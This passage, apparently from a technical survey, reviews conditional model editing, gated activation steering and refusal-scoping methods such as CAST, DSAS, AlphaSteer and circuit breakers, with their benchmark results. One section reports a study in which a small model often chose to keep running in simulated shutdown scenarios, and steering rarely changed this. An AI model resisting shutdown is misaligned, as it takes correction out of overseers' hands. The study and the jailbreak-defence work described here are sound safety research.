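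After an edit with ROME, which rewrites the weights of a single layer, the averages were 0.08 and 0.75. The 0.08 means that at most 8 percent of answers still stated the figure's real position on the other issue. ROME's errors were concentrated on questions about the edited figure, much as SERAC's were in the same-subject test, although ROME has no classifier that could have caused them. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the averages were 0.04 and 0.01, so errors were nearly universal.

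The other experiment, from *PersonaEdit*, concerns people's own opinions. For each of ten survey respondents, the researchers edited 120 of that person's answers on one topic into Llama 3.1 8B, then checked how well the model predicted the person's remaining answers. Accuracy on the same topic rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points, but it fell for four respondents. Accuracy on other topics rose by an average of 3.5 points, with gains for nine respondents. The same-topic results ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 22.6, so the difference between the two averages probably means little. But the edits clearly affected answers to questions outside their topic, including some on distant subjects such as race.

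This might be welcome in a personalised assistant, since the model got better at predicting the person, but for a conditional edit it means the edit has spread beyond its intended context. How similar the questions were in meaning did not reliably predict which answers would change, and the researchers suggest that similarity between the model's hidden states predicts this better. The next section covers detectors that read a model's activations, which are motivated by the same idea.

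### A trait on one topic

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Personality For Large Language Models*, replaced the two sentiments in ConvSent's design with three personality traits: neuroticism, extraversion and agreeableness. A trait affects the manner of an opinion as well as whether it is for or against. Their benchmark, PersonalityEdit (unrelated to PersonaEdit), covers 2,000 topics. Each edit names a topic and a trait. For example, a model edited to be neurotic about the band Coldplay might answer that the hype around them "make[s] me feel a little overwhelmed". The edited topic is the "inner" topic, and all others are "outer" topics, on which the model's output should not change.

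This gives a personality edit a locality target. As in ConvSent, however, the outer topics are just the remaining ones, and the benchmark doesn't single out other bands.

Mao and colleagues measured edit success and drawdown by likelihood, as in ConvSent. They also had the edited models generate answers and used a classifier to identify which of the three traits each answer showed. In the results below for Llama-2-7b-chat, higher is better except for drawdown.

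| Method | Edit success | Drawdown | Answers showing the requested trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 51.7 | 0.22 | no fluent text |
| MEND | 48.6 | 0.79 | 29.8% |
| IKE (worked examples in the prompt) | 45.8 | 14.11 | 72.0% |
| Plain instruction in the prompt | 35.3 | 23.83 | 68.5% |

SERAC had the best success score and the best drawdown, but its counterfactual model had trouble producing complete sentences. MEND produced the requested trait about as often as random guessing among three traits would. The prompting methods produced the trait most reliably but had the worst success scores. Mao and colleagues reasonably conclude that likelihood-based scores may not be reliable for this kind of task. The same doubt applies to SERAC's 0.991 on ConvSent, although the sample replies there were at least readable.

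SERAC's figure in the drawdown column is low, but its edit didn't work, and the last section explained why locality means little in that case. Prompting's figures are high, presumably because nothing removes the prompt when the topic changes. A scope classifier could remove it. Combining a classifier with a prompt failed in 2022 because the 90-million-parameter chatbot didn't follow its instruction, but Llama-2 evidently does. Mao and colleagues did not test this combination, which looks like the natural next step from their results.

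### Moral judgements

In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) applied the editing framework to moral judgements. They had GPT-4 write more than 1,200 edits drawn from four ethical theories. Each edit takes a statement made up of an action, a verb and a judgement, and replaces the judgement with a less usual one. For example, the edited model should complete "Confessing to a mistake demonstrates" with "self-incrimination" instead of "accountability".

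Every edit comes with ten neighbourhood prompts, which describe other actions that should keep the original judgement. If the edit changes the judgement of stealing from a store from "criminal activity" to "social rebellion", the neighbourhood prompts mention fraud, bribery, tax evasion and smuggling. These are much closer to the edited case than ConvSent's random topics are, so they could show whether the edit also softened the model's judgements of crime in general.

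Ripa and Davies first scored locality in the standard way. Every method got an identical score, so the test couldn't tell them apart. They therefore measured how far the probability of a judgement moved:

neighbourhood score = average of |P_edited(y | x) − P_original(y | x)|

where x is a neighbourhood prompt and y the judgement. Lower is better. On GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, the averages were 0.0005 for fine-tuning, 0.0009 for LoRA, 0.0004 for ROME, 0.0027 for IKE and 0.0 for SERAC.

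If these numbers are taken at face value, almost any method can edit a moral judgement without disturbing neighbouring ones, which is hard to reconcile with what Cao and colleagues found for ROME and LoRA. Ripa and Davies call their own prompts and evaluation method limited. The score is one possible explanation. A word that starts with a probability of 0.002 can lose at most 0.002, even if the edit reduces its probability to zero, so small differences are reassuring only if the judgement was likely to begin with.

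In measurements taken before any editing, the usual judgement was clearly more likely than the unusual one for utilitarian edits and slightly more likely for deontological (rule-based) ones, but only about as likely for care ethics and virtue ethics. For every method except SERAC, the neighbourhood scores also changed most for utilitarianism, less for deontology and hardly at all for the other two. This would make sense if the score mainly reflected how much probability there was to lose. Dividing each change by the original probability would be a simple check.

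SERAC's zero is easier to believe, since its original model answers whenever the classifier does not activate. But SERAC gave the new judgement on only 75 percent of prompts that reworded the action and 73 percent of those that reworded the verb, compared with 86 and 93 percent for LoRA. Ripa and Davies do not separate failures of the classifier from failures of the counterfactual model. If many of them were missed activations, SERAC's perfect locality came partly from a classifier that activated too rarely.

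The benchmark also does not specify how far a moral edit should reach. One of its edits changes what keeping promises demonstrates, from "reliability" to "self-rigidity". Another part of the dataset contains more specific actions, such as keeping a promise to a friend under difficult circumstances. Someone who had come to see promise-keeping as rigid would presumably judge the friend's case the same way, but the researchers edit and test the broad and specific actions separately. The locality score could depend on whether the developer counts the friend's case as part of the target class.

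## Steering gated by the model's own activations

SERAC needs a scope classifier to detect questions in the target class and a second language model to answer them. A developer who can read and change a model's hidden states may need neither, because those states already carry information about the prompt's subject, and adding a vector to them changes the answer. Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), from Lee and colleagues, uses hidden states both to detect the target class and to change the answer. In their experiments, the disposition is refusal and the target class is a kind of request, such as harmful requests or requests about the law.

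### Two vectors from contrasting examples

CAST requires a behaviour vector, which pushes the model towards refusing, and a condition vector, which helps detect the target class. Each comes from a contrast set, a collection of paired examples that differ in the relevant feature.

To build the behaviour vector, the researchers combined 100 instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary requests, with 100 typical openings of refusals and compliant answers, making 10,000 pairs. In one pair, "Explain dark matter" is followed by "Sorry I can't" on one side and "Sure! Let me" on the other. The researchers averaged the hidden states over the opening words only. Both sides concern dark matter, so they differ mainly in whether the answer begins as a refusal.

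The researchers built the condition vector by contrasting prompts instead of answers. A language model wrote 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories, and they paired each of these 4,050 prompts with a random Alpaca instruction as the harmless example. For this vector, they averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt.

The last step is the same for both vectors. At each layer, the researchers subtract the mean of all the examples, apply principal component analysis, and keep only the first component, which is the direction in which the examples vary most. The analysis doesn't use the labels "harmful" and "harmless", so this component separates the two groups only if harm is the largest source of variation. If the harmful prompts were also much longer, the vector might partly capture length. Lee and colleagues mention a similar risk in averaging over long prompts.

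### The similarity test

When a prompt arrives, CAST projects its hidden state h onto the condition vector c at a chosen layer, then measures the cosine similarity between h and the projection:

projection = [(h·c) ÷ (c·c)] × c

similarity = (h · projection) ÷ (|h| × |projection|)

The length of the projection is |h·c| ÷ |c|. Substituting this and the first line into the second gives (h·c)² ÷ |c|² on top and |h| × |h·c| ÷ |c| underneath, which simplifies to

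similarity = |h·c| ÷ (|h| × |c|)

The cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c equals the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between h and c. For example, if h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 9 ÷ (5 × 3) = 0.6. The cosine of the angle between h and c is also 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.

Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a hidden state of (−3, 4) also scores 0.6, although it points away from c. In practice, Lee and colleagues first apply tanh to the projection, which maps each entry into the range from −1 to 1. They report that this makes the test more predictable, but the score is then no longer exactly the absolute cosine.

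The gate opens if the score falls on the chosen side of a threshold. The researchers choose the layer, threshold and direction (above or below) by grid search, trying every combination and keeping the one with the best F1 score on the training prompts. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of openings that were correct and the share of target-class prompts on which the gate opened.

The settings differ a good deal between models. In Hermes 2 Pro, an eight-billion-parameter model, the gate for harmful prompts opens when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048. In the small Qwen 1.5 model, it opens when the similarity at layer 8 is above 0.031. The search finds the side of the threshold on which each model's harmful prompts tend to fall, so a high similarity doesn't indicate harm in every model.

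A gate can separate prompts by only a narrow margin. In *CAST*, an online demonstration by Lee, Padhi and colleagues, the model is meant to refuse requests about legal matters, and the best gate had an F1 score of 0.829. If its two kinds of error were equally common, it would miss about 17 percent of legal prompts, and about 17 percent of the prompts that opened it would not be about legal matters. The gate opened for scores below 0.038 and classified all eight demonstration prompts correctly. However, a request for a short story about a dog scored 0.0394, closer to the threshold than a question about medical malpractice liability, which scored 0.0352.

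CAST runs the test only once, on the first pass through the model, which processes the prompt. The test comes at an earlier layer than the steering, so the same pass can do both. If the gate opens, the behaviour vector stays on for every later pass. CAST therefore can't correct a wrong decision while the model is generating its answer, or start steering if a harmless prompt leads to a harmful answer.

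### Harmful and harmless prompts

Lee and colleagues tested the gate on 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless Alpaca instructions, none of them from the training set. They compared each original model with a version that always received the behaviour vector and a version that received it only when the gate opened. The table gives the refusal rates, in percent, for three of the seven models.

| Model | Prompts | Original | Always steered | CAST |
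|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 (1.8B) | Harmful | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 |
| | Harmless | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| OLMo | Harmful | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 |
| | Harmless | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | Harmful | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 |
| | Harmless | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |

Without the gate, the steered models refused around nine in ten harmless requests. With it, these models refused harmless requests 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points more often than they did without steering. Among all seven models, Zephyr had the largest rise, from 0.2 to 6.8 percent.

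Dividing the increase in refusals under gated steering by the increase under constant steering gives a rough estimate of how often the gate opened. In Hermes 2 Pro, constant steering raised harmless refusals by 90.8 points and gated steering raised them by 1.4, so the gate probably opened on about 1.5 percent of harmless prompts. The same calculation for harmful prompts gives 81 percent, so the gate probably failed to open on nearly a fifth of them. Both estimates assume that the vector has about the same effect on prompts where the gate opens as on the others.

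The refusal rates are less certain than the differences between them. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if a classifier labelled it as one or it contained any phrase from a list that included "sorry", "illegal" and "harm". An answer that explained how to commit a crime and added that doing so was illegal would therefore count as a refusal.

A more serious limitation is that the harmless prompts were easy to distinguish from the harmful ones. One example is "Name two countries that use the Euro as their currency." The harmless prompts also came from the same dataset as the harmless examples used to build the gate. The experiment therefore shows that CAST can separate two very different collections of prompts, but not how it handles prompts close to the boundary between them.

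### Rules about topics

A second set of experiments used narrower classes. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each Alpaca prompt to involve sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health advice, while keeping a similar sentence structure. "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three aspects of copyright law" in the legal version and "Write three factors affecting digestive well-being" in the health version. This tests topic detection better because the gate can't rely on the form of the request.

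For each topic, Lee and colleagues built a condition vector from 700 prompts on that topic and 3,500 from the other five groups, including the original prompts. They could then make a model refuse prompts on one topic or on any of several. Subtracting the behaviour vector instead of adding it removed existing refusals on a topic. Rules that added refusals and rules that removed them could run together, but the researchers found that they sometimes conflicted and that the added refusals then became less reliable.

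Reversing the comparison produces the opposite rule. If a gate opens on health questions when the similarity is above the threshold, switching to "below" makes it open on everything else, so the model refuses unless the topic is health. This would suit a health assistant, whose developer can't list every subject it should decline. The rule also worked on four kinds of request that were absent from training (gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware), because the gate only has to detect the permitted topic.

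A model restricted to hate speech refused other requests more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions. To explain this, Lee and colleagues converted the prompts into sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how far each topic lay from the rest. The restriction worked better for more distant topics. A developer who wants to limit candour to one profession would probably have more trouble with law, which overlaps with business, health and crime, than with a field that shares less vocabulary and purpose with other subjects.

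### Near misses and mathematics

Two later papers tested CAST on harder inputs. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) started with 50 prompts per model that had drawn harmful answers from that model. They generated ten benign neighbours for each prompt. Five kept the prompt's structure but changed its purpose, and five used its harmful words in an innocent question. For a request to make a pistol fire silently, a neighbour of the first kind might be "How do I make a washing machine run quietly?" and one of the second kind might be "How do museums label antique pistols?"

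The first three numeric columns show the percentage of these neighbours that the model did not refuse. The last column shows the change in MMLU accuracy under CAST, in percentage points.

| Model | Original | Always steered | CAST | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 66.8 | 82.4 | −3.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2 | 63.2 | 91.4 | −1.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1 | 47.8 | 70.8 | −0.07 |
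| Gemma-3-4B | 98.8 | 28.4 | 76.8 | −0.52 |

The gate was still much better than constant steering. But on Llama it made the model refuse about a quarter of the near misses it would otherwise have answered, while the MMLU score hardly moved. The two models with the smallest MMLU losses had the largest losses on near misses. The causes differed between these two models, with false activations coming more from the structure of the request on Llama and more from harmful words on Gemma.

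Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, applied CAST to three models and tested them on two sets of mathematics problems, which hardly resemble harmful requests. The original models solved between 44 and 96 percent of the problems, depending on the model and set. With CAST, all three scored zero on both sets. Sheng and colleagues think the gate misclassified the problems as malicious and so triggered refusals.

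A score of exactly zero is extreme, and the researchers were testing a competitor to their own method. In *PatchBench*, CAST loses little on MMLU, which also includes mathematics, so the failure seems to depend heavily on the gate's calibration. Still, a threshold that separates harmful prompts from Alpaca instructions may misclassify a long word problem as harmful, and a developer who tests only on Alpaca instructions wouldn't notice.

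### A strength for every token

CAST makes one yes-or-no decision about a whole prompt. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS), replace it with a separate strength for every token at every steered layer. If t is the token's hidden state and T(t) is what some steering method would turn it into, then

t′ = (1 − g) × t + g × T(t)

g = σ(θ·t + b)

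σ is the same S-shaped function as in the edit-success score, so g lies between 0 and 1. The list of numbers θ and the number b come from logistic regression, a simple classifier. If θ·t + b is 3, g is 0.95 and the token gets 95 percent of the full change, while at −3, g is 0.05 and the token gets 5 percent.

The main application was reducing toxic language. The researchers trained the classifiers on just 32 toxic sentences and 32 non-toxic controls. They averaged the hidden states over each sentence because no labels showed which words made it toxic. At run time, they applied the classifier to single tokens.

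To compare methods, they chose the steering strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5 percent or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3 percent. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The toxicity scores were:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
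| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Constant steering | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| The same steering with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

DSAS improved on constant steering in all three models. On Gemma, constant steering did far better than CAST, so a gate doesn't guarantee a better trade-off by this measure. DSAS and constant steering both lowered Gemma's MMLU score from 53.1 percent to about 51.8. Constant steering also raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 14.81 to 15.52, while with DSAS it was 14.78. The gate therefore prevented the rise in perplexity but not the drop in MMLU score, although toxic language would rarely appear in either the Wikipedia text or the exam questions.

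A small demonstration shows how steering can affect unrelated text. The researchers steered Qwen away from the subject of bananas, using closely matched controls. For example, they paired a sentence giving the banana plant's scientific name with one giving the domestic cat's. They then had the model continue the opening of a fairy tale. The original model wrote about an old man in a forest with two sons. With constant steering, it wrote about creating an instance of a "User" class in a program. With DSAS, it wrote about an old man who had many children and loved them very much. This story was sensible and on topic, but it differed from the original model's, so it would fail a locality test based on exact wording.

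DSAS also depends on how well the classifier separates the two groups. A classifier that has learned nothing gives values near 0.5, so every token gets about half the change. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues reasonably see some advantage in this, because the method falls back on ordinary steering instead of failing completely. For a conditional edit, however, this fallback is still a failure, because the gate was supposed to keep the change out of other contexts.

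*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, a 2026 paper on a nearest-neighbour gate, calculates a graded strength once, from the last token of the prompt, and uses it for the whole answer. The strength depends on the distance to the kth-nearest example of undesired behaviour. Using the kth-nearest example instead of the nearest reduces the influence of any single example.

### Changing only some neurons

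When the gate opens in CAST or DSAS, the steering vector can change every number in the hidden state. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) calls these numbers neurons and adds two gates that select which ones to change.

The separability gate selects neurons in advance, keeping only those whose activations reliably differ between toxic and non-toxic text. For an uninformative neuron, the chance that a random toxic example produces a higher activation than a random non-toxic one is 0.5. With 700 examples of each kind, the gate keeps a neuron if this chance is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

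The posterior gate checks the remaining neurons at every token. It represents a neuron's activations on each kind of text by a bell curve and allows a change only if the current value is more likely under the toxic curve. If a neuron averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on other text, with equal spread, the gate opens for values above 1. The combined rule is

h′ = h + α × g × (m₁ ⊙ m₂ ⊙ v)

where g is the gate from CAST or DSAS, m₁ and m₂ are lists of zeros and ones from the two new gates, and ⊙ multiplies lists entry by entry. Whenever g is zero, the new gates make no difference. When g opens by mistake, they can limit the damage by leaving many neurons alone. In terms of the earlier formula for gates, they reduce the average change when the gate opens.

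Fereidouni and colleagues set the same limits on perplexity and MMLU losses, but measured MMLU by the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. In Gemma-3 4B, 6.52 percent of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.52 percent with DSAS and 0.48 percent with DSAS plus both new gates. Adding the gates to CAST reduced toxic continuations from 3.70 to 2.14 percent.

Most of the improvement came from the posterior gate, which outperformed the separability gate in seven of eight comparisons across models, tasks and base methods. In Qwen-3 with DSAS, the posterior gate alone produced 1.86 percent toxic continuations, compared with 2.32 percent for both gates together.

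On unrelated text, the best Gemma setting raised Wikipedia perplexity from 16.06 to 16.54 and lowered the average probability of the correct MMLU answer from 0.586 to 0.569. DSAS alone gave a perplexity of 15.76 and a probability of 0.573. So changing fewer neurons didn't keep unrelated behaviour closer to the original in this comparison, but it let the researchers remove much more toxicity within the limits they had set.

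### Gates that learn a strength or keep a memory

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, wanted to combine several changes at once, such as answering in Polish and being formal. Constant steering does this badly because the vectors interfere with each other. Their contextual gates calculate a strength for each change from the current hidden state:

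strength = w·h + b

h′ = h + strength × d

where d is the fixed direction for the attribute, and w and b are learned separately at each layer. Training adjusts w and b so that the model assigns a higher probability to example answers with the desired attribute. For combinations, the researchers train the gates together, so that each adapts to the changes made by the others.

Across nine models and 126 combinations of a language and a behaviour, the jointly trained gates scored 82.5 out of 100, against 49.6 for constant steering and 72.4 for prompting alone. The score combined success on both attributes with the answer's relevance.

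The researchers tested the effect of steering on unrelated questions with four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and two Llama models. Without steering, the models averaged 70.7 percent accuracy. When one attribute was steered, accuracy was 68.1 percent with the gate and 62.3 percent at constant strength. With two attributes, it was 63.9 percent with the gates and 41.6 percent at constant strength. Gated steering did less damage than constant steering, but gated steering of one attribute still lowered accuracy by 2.6 points.

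Some loss is unsurprising, because nothing in the training objective rewards closing these gates on unrelated inputs. The training examples all show the desired attribute, and a penalty pulls each gate's output towards a fixed strength to keep the gates from closing. To use the method for a conditional edit, a developer would presumably need to add out-of-class examples on which the correct strength is zero.

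Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, studied a different problem: which tokens to steer when only a fixed share of them may be changed. Their simpler gate steers the tokens whose hidden states are least aligned with the desired behaviour. The trajectory-aware version also keeps a running average of past misalignment. Writing eₜ for the shortfall at token t and ēₜ for the running average, the rule is

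ēₜ = (1 − β) × ēₜ₋₁ + β × eₜ

chance of steering = p₀ + k₁ × eₜ + k₂ × ēₜ

with the chance limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose p₀ is 0.3, k₁ is 0.1, and both k₂ and β are 0.2. A single shortfall of 2 after a well-aligned passage gives a running average of 0.4 and a 58 percent chance of steering. After a long run of such shortfalls, the average approaches 2 and the chance reaches 90 percent. The gate thus responds more strongly to a sustained drift than to one stray word.

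When only a few tokens could be steered, the two gates changed behaviour two to three times as much as choosing tokens at random or by the model's uncertainty. On the emotion tasks, which aimed to make text more fearful or sad, steering about half of the tokens with the trajectory-aware gate achieved around 90 percent of the effect of steering them all.

The researchers also steered Gemma 2 2B against toxicity while it answered ordinary instructions. Perplexity was 23.0 without steering, 23.9 when the trajectory-aware gate steered about half of the tokens, and 41.2 when every token was steered. GPT-5-mini, used as a judge, rated the answers produced with the gate better than the unsteered ones 56.2 percent of the time.

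This is good evidence that the method preserves quality, but not that it is local, because if a judge prefers the edited model's answers, those answers must have changed. The researchers also calibrate p₀ so that the gate uses its allowance, so a harmless question about gardening may get a good deal of steering too. These gates find the best moments to intervene in an answer, but a conditional edit would still need another gate to determine whether to intervene at all.

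### Making the change vanish on benign inputs

AlphaSteer, Sheng and colleagues' own method, has no switch. They apply the same calculation to every prompt but design it so that the result is close to zero on benign ones:

h′ = h + λ × M × P × h

The matrix P removes from h every direction that benign hidden states occupy, leaving only the part in their null space, the directions in which no benign example has any component. The researchers then fit the matrix M so that, for harmful prompts, M × P × h comes close to a vector r that induces refusal. λ sets the strength of the steering.

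Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and all the benign states lie along the first axis, such as (5, 0). P keeps only the second number, so it turns (5, 0) into (0, 0), and steering adds nothing. A harmful prompt at (3, 2) becomes (0, 2), which M turns into the refusal vector r. If a new benign prompt lands at (5, 0.2), P turns it into (0, 0.2), and steering adds a tenth of r.

In a real model, a large and varied set of benign examples has at least a small component in almost every direction, which leaves little or no exact null space. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the directions in which the benign examples vary least as the null space. The change is then only approximately zero, even on the examples used to construct P.

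They tested the method on 100 harmful questions disguised with seven jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's refusals. The average share of attacks that failed rose from 48.0 to 91.9 percent on Llama 3.1 8B, from 20.6 to 97.3 percent on Qwen2.5 7B and from 24.7 to 98.2 percent on Gemma 2 9B. They also tested it on unrelated inputs, covering general instruction-following, mathematics and safe questions that sound dangerous. The average score there went from 67.1 to 67.3 on Llama, from 77.6 to 75.9 on Qwen and from 63.8 to 62.4 on Gemma.

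Canesse and colleagues found larger losses. With AlphaSteer, MMLU accuracy fell by 2.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 4.9 on Qwen2.5 3B and more than 10 on both Mistral 7B and Gemma-3 4B. Llama, which lost the least on MMLU, lost the most on benign neighbours, at 23.3 points. The other three models lost between 3.4 and 4.4 points there, much less than with CAST.

Only Llama appears in both papers, so differences between models may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that the null space protects only the kinds of benign input that the developer collected. This MMLU test puts five worked examples before each question, which may produce hidden states with components missing from that collection. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues add that AlphaSteer must learn a very large number of values and can overfit when examples are scarce. On this evidence, the null-space constraint is unlikely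 to replace a test on near misses.

### A gate for shutdown responses

Gated steering can target behaviour other than refusal and toxicity. In a small study, *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (September 2026), Davaripour tried to change how a model responds to simulated shutdowns. In each shutdown scenario, the model chose between STOP, which accepts the shutdown, and KEEP, which leaves the process running. The controls, which also had two possible answers, were ordinary tasks and other scenarios without a shutdown.

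A classifier uses the model's activations at three layers to estimate the probability that the prompt concerns a shutdown. If that probability is at least 0.45 and the model favours KEEP, the procedure tries to steer it towards STOP. The steering direction comes from gradients, which measure how small changes in the hidden state would alter the relative scores of the two answers. The procedure tries five strengths, starting with the weakest, and accepts the first that changes the answer to STOP without moving much probability away from the two valid options. If none succeeds, the procedure leaves the original answer unchanged.

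Davaripour tested 192 new scenarios, half of them controls, and presented each one twice, once in each answer order. The classifier detected 72 of the 96 shutdown scenarios and wrongly flagged 8 of the 96 controls. The model originally chose KEEP in 84 presentations of the detected shutdown scenarios, and the procedure changed 2 of those answers to STOP. It changed none of the 192 control answers.

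### What a closed gate guarantees

When CAST's gate stays closed for a whole answer, the original model produces that answer. In Lee and colleagues' demonstration, the gate stayed closed on four requests unrelated to law. The model always took the most probable next token, and all four outputs matched the original model's word for word.

The guarantee holds only if the gate closes completely. DSAS's steering strength can come very close to zero but never reaches it, and AlphaSteer's change is only approximately zero. These methods may leave an answer unchanged in practice, but a developer has to measure whether they do.

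It also requires the gate to stay closed throughout. If a token-level gate opens on the tenth token of an answer and closes on the eleventh, the model doesn't return to its original computation, because later tokens depend on the hidden states of earlier ones, including the steered token.

How often the gate closes on the right inputs depends on the detector. Under CAST, a benign question that reuses the wording of a harmful one may well open the gate, and the guarantee of unchanged behaviour then doesn't apply. The original behaviour may also be undesirable. If the gate stays closed on a harmful prompt, Hermes 2 Pro responds as it did before the edit, when it refused only 19.3 percent of the harmful prompts in the test.

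## Training a model to refuse by domain

The gates in the last section have to run for as long as the product does. A developer can instead try to put the restriction into the model's weights by fine-tuning it to answer requests in some domains and refuse requests in others.

A bank might want its assistant to refuse only requests for tax advice, or to refuse everything except questions about accounts. CAST could switch between these two kinds of rule by reversing its gate's comparison, but a trained condition has no comparison to reverse. For the first rule, the developer can collect a fair sample of tax questions to refuse. The second rule is harder to train because the requests to refuse include recipes, Latin homework and topics the bank hasn't anticipated. No training set can cover them all, so the model has to refuse kinds of request that weren't in its training data.

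### Permitted, refused and unseen tasks

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) studied the permit-only form, which they call scoping, in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. They were concerned with products such as shopping bots that will also write code for anyone who asks.

Most of their requests come from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks. They grouped these into categories such as sentiment analysis (deciding whether a film review is positive, for example), summarisation and question answering. To these they added GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the general requests in Alpaca. Each experiment divides the categories into three sets:

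- The accept set contains tasks that the model should still perform.
- The seen-reject set contains tasks that the training examples teach it to refuse.
- The unseen-reject set contains the remaining categories, which it should also refuse although none of them appeared in training.

The researchers usually trained on 2,048 prompts from the accept set and 2,048 from the seen-reject set, then tested on 256 new prompts per category. Ideally, the model would refuse nothing in the accept set and everything in both reject sets. Refusing a permitted request is a false activation, and answering a request from either reject set is a missed activation.

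Testing requires the unseen set because two rules can fit the same training data. A model trained to summarise news articles and refuse sums may have learned "refuse everything except summaries" or just "refuse sums". Both rules give perfect scores on the seen tasks, and only a new kind of request, such as one for a recipe, can distinguish them.

### Five ways to restrict a model

The simplest method is a system prompt. For sentiment analysis, it told the model to answer only sentiment analysis requests and to respond "I cannot answer that." to all others. The researchers also used this prompt with every other method, during both training and testing.

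Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the dataset's own answer to permitted requests and to respond to all other requests with "I cannot answer that."

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Yunis and colleagues paired the dataset's answer with the refusal, marking the answer as preferred for permitted requests and the refusal as preferred for the rest. A further term penalises large departures from the model's original behaviour.

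The probe leaves the language model frozen. It averages the hidden states over the prompt at each layer, concatenates these averages and feeds them to a small neural network, which classifies the prompt as one to accept or refuse. The probe is a run-time gate and a useful comparison for the trained conditions.

Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues designed for dangerous requests, train the model's hidden states instead of its answers. Let r(x) be the original model's hidden states on request x at certain layers, and r′(x) the new model's. The method uses one loss for permitted requests and another for requests to refuse:

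L_accept = |r(x) − r′(x)|²

L_reject = max(0, cos(r(x), r′(x)))

total loss = α(t) × L_accept + β(t) × L_reject

The weights α and β change with the training step t. The accept loss is zero when the hidden states have not moved. The reject loss is zero when the angle between the new state and the original is 90° or more. If the original state is (3, 4), leaving it there gives a reject loss of 1, and moving it to (4, −3) gives a loss of 0.

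The accept loss measures locality almost directly. Yunis and colleagues trained only the first 20 layers and compared the states at layers 10 and 20, so an accept loss of zero would mean everything after layer 20 ran as before.

The reject loss disrupts the original answer without specifying a new one. When the researchers asked a model trained with circuit breakers for a letter to its younger self, it produced "words words TV, words TV". They counted such repetition as a refusal, along with any answer with a word such as "cannot" or "sorry" in its first 30 characters. This rule is reasonable for measuring whether the restriction works, but a bank would presumably want to add a more polite message.

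### Results on unseen tasks

In one experiment with Mistral-7B, the accept set covered six kinds of classification and generation task: sentiment analysis, toxic language detection, summarisation, text completion, story composition and dialogue. The seen-reject set covered mathematics problems and working out the result of a described function. Question answering and Alpaca's general requests were unseen. The first three columns give the share of requests refused. The last gives the quality of the answers to permitted requests, measured by accuracy or by overlap with a reference answer.

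| Method | Permitted | Seen reject | Unseen reject | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.91 | – |

The fine-tuned model refused 95 percent of the kinds of task it had been trained to refuse but only 28 percent of the kinds it had not seen in training (third column), which is worse than the system prompt alone. The training apparently taught the model something like "refuse calculations" and made it less likely to follow the broader instruction in its prompt. A developer who tested only the kinds of task used in training would have missed this.

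The probe did best on unseen tasks but wrongly refused 19 percent of permitted requests. Circuit breakers wrongly refused 10 percent and matched the system prompt on both this rate and task score. The accept loss should produce this result because it keeps the model close to its starting point, including its mistakes.

The fine-tuned model almost never refused a permitted request, but its task score rose from 0.25 to 0.46 because the training also taught it to give better answers. A developer would probably welcome the improvement, but locality requires behaviour on permitted requests to stay the same, and by that definition this is a large change. A low refusal rate on permitted requests therefore doesn't show that the edit left the model's behaviour on them unchanged.

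Yunis and colleagues also swapped the sets, so the model should answer only mathematics and program tasks and refuse the six language categories. Refusal of unseen tasks rose to 0.52 with fine-tuning, 0.78 with DPO and 0.96 with circuit breakers, while the probe scored 0.93. The model may have learned a broader rule from six kinds of refused task than from two. But the unseen tasks were mostly language tasks, so they were also closer to the refused examples than before, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

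### The variety of refused examples

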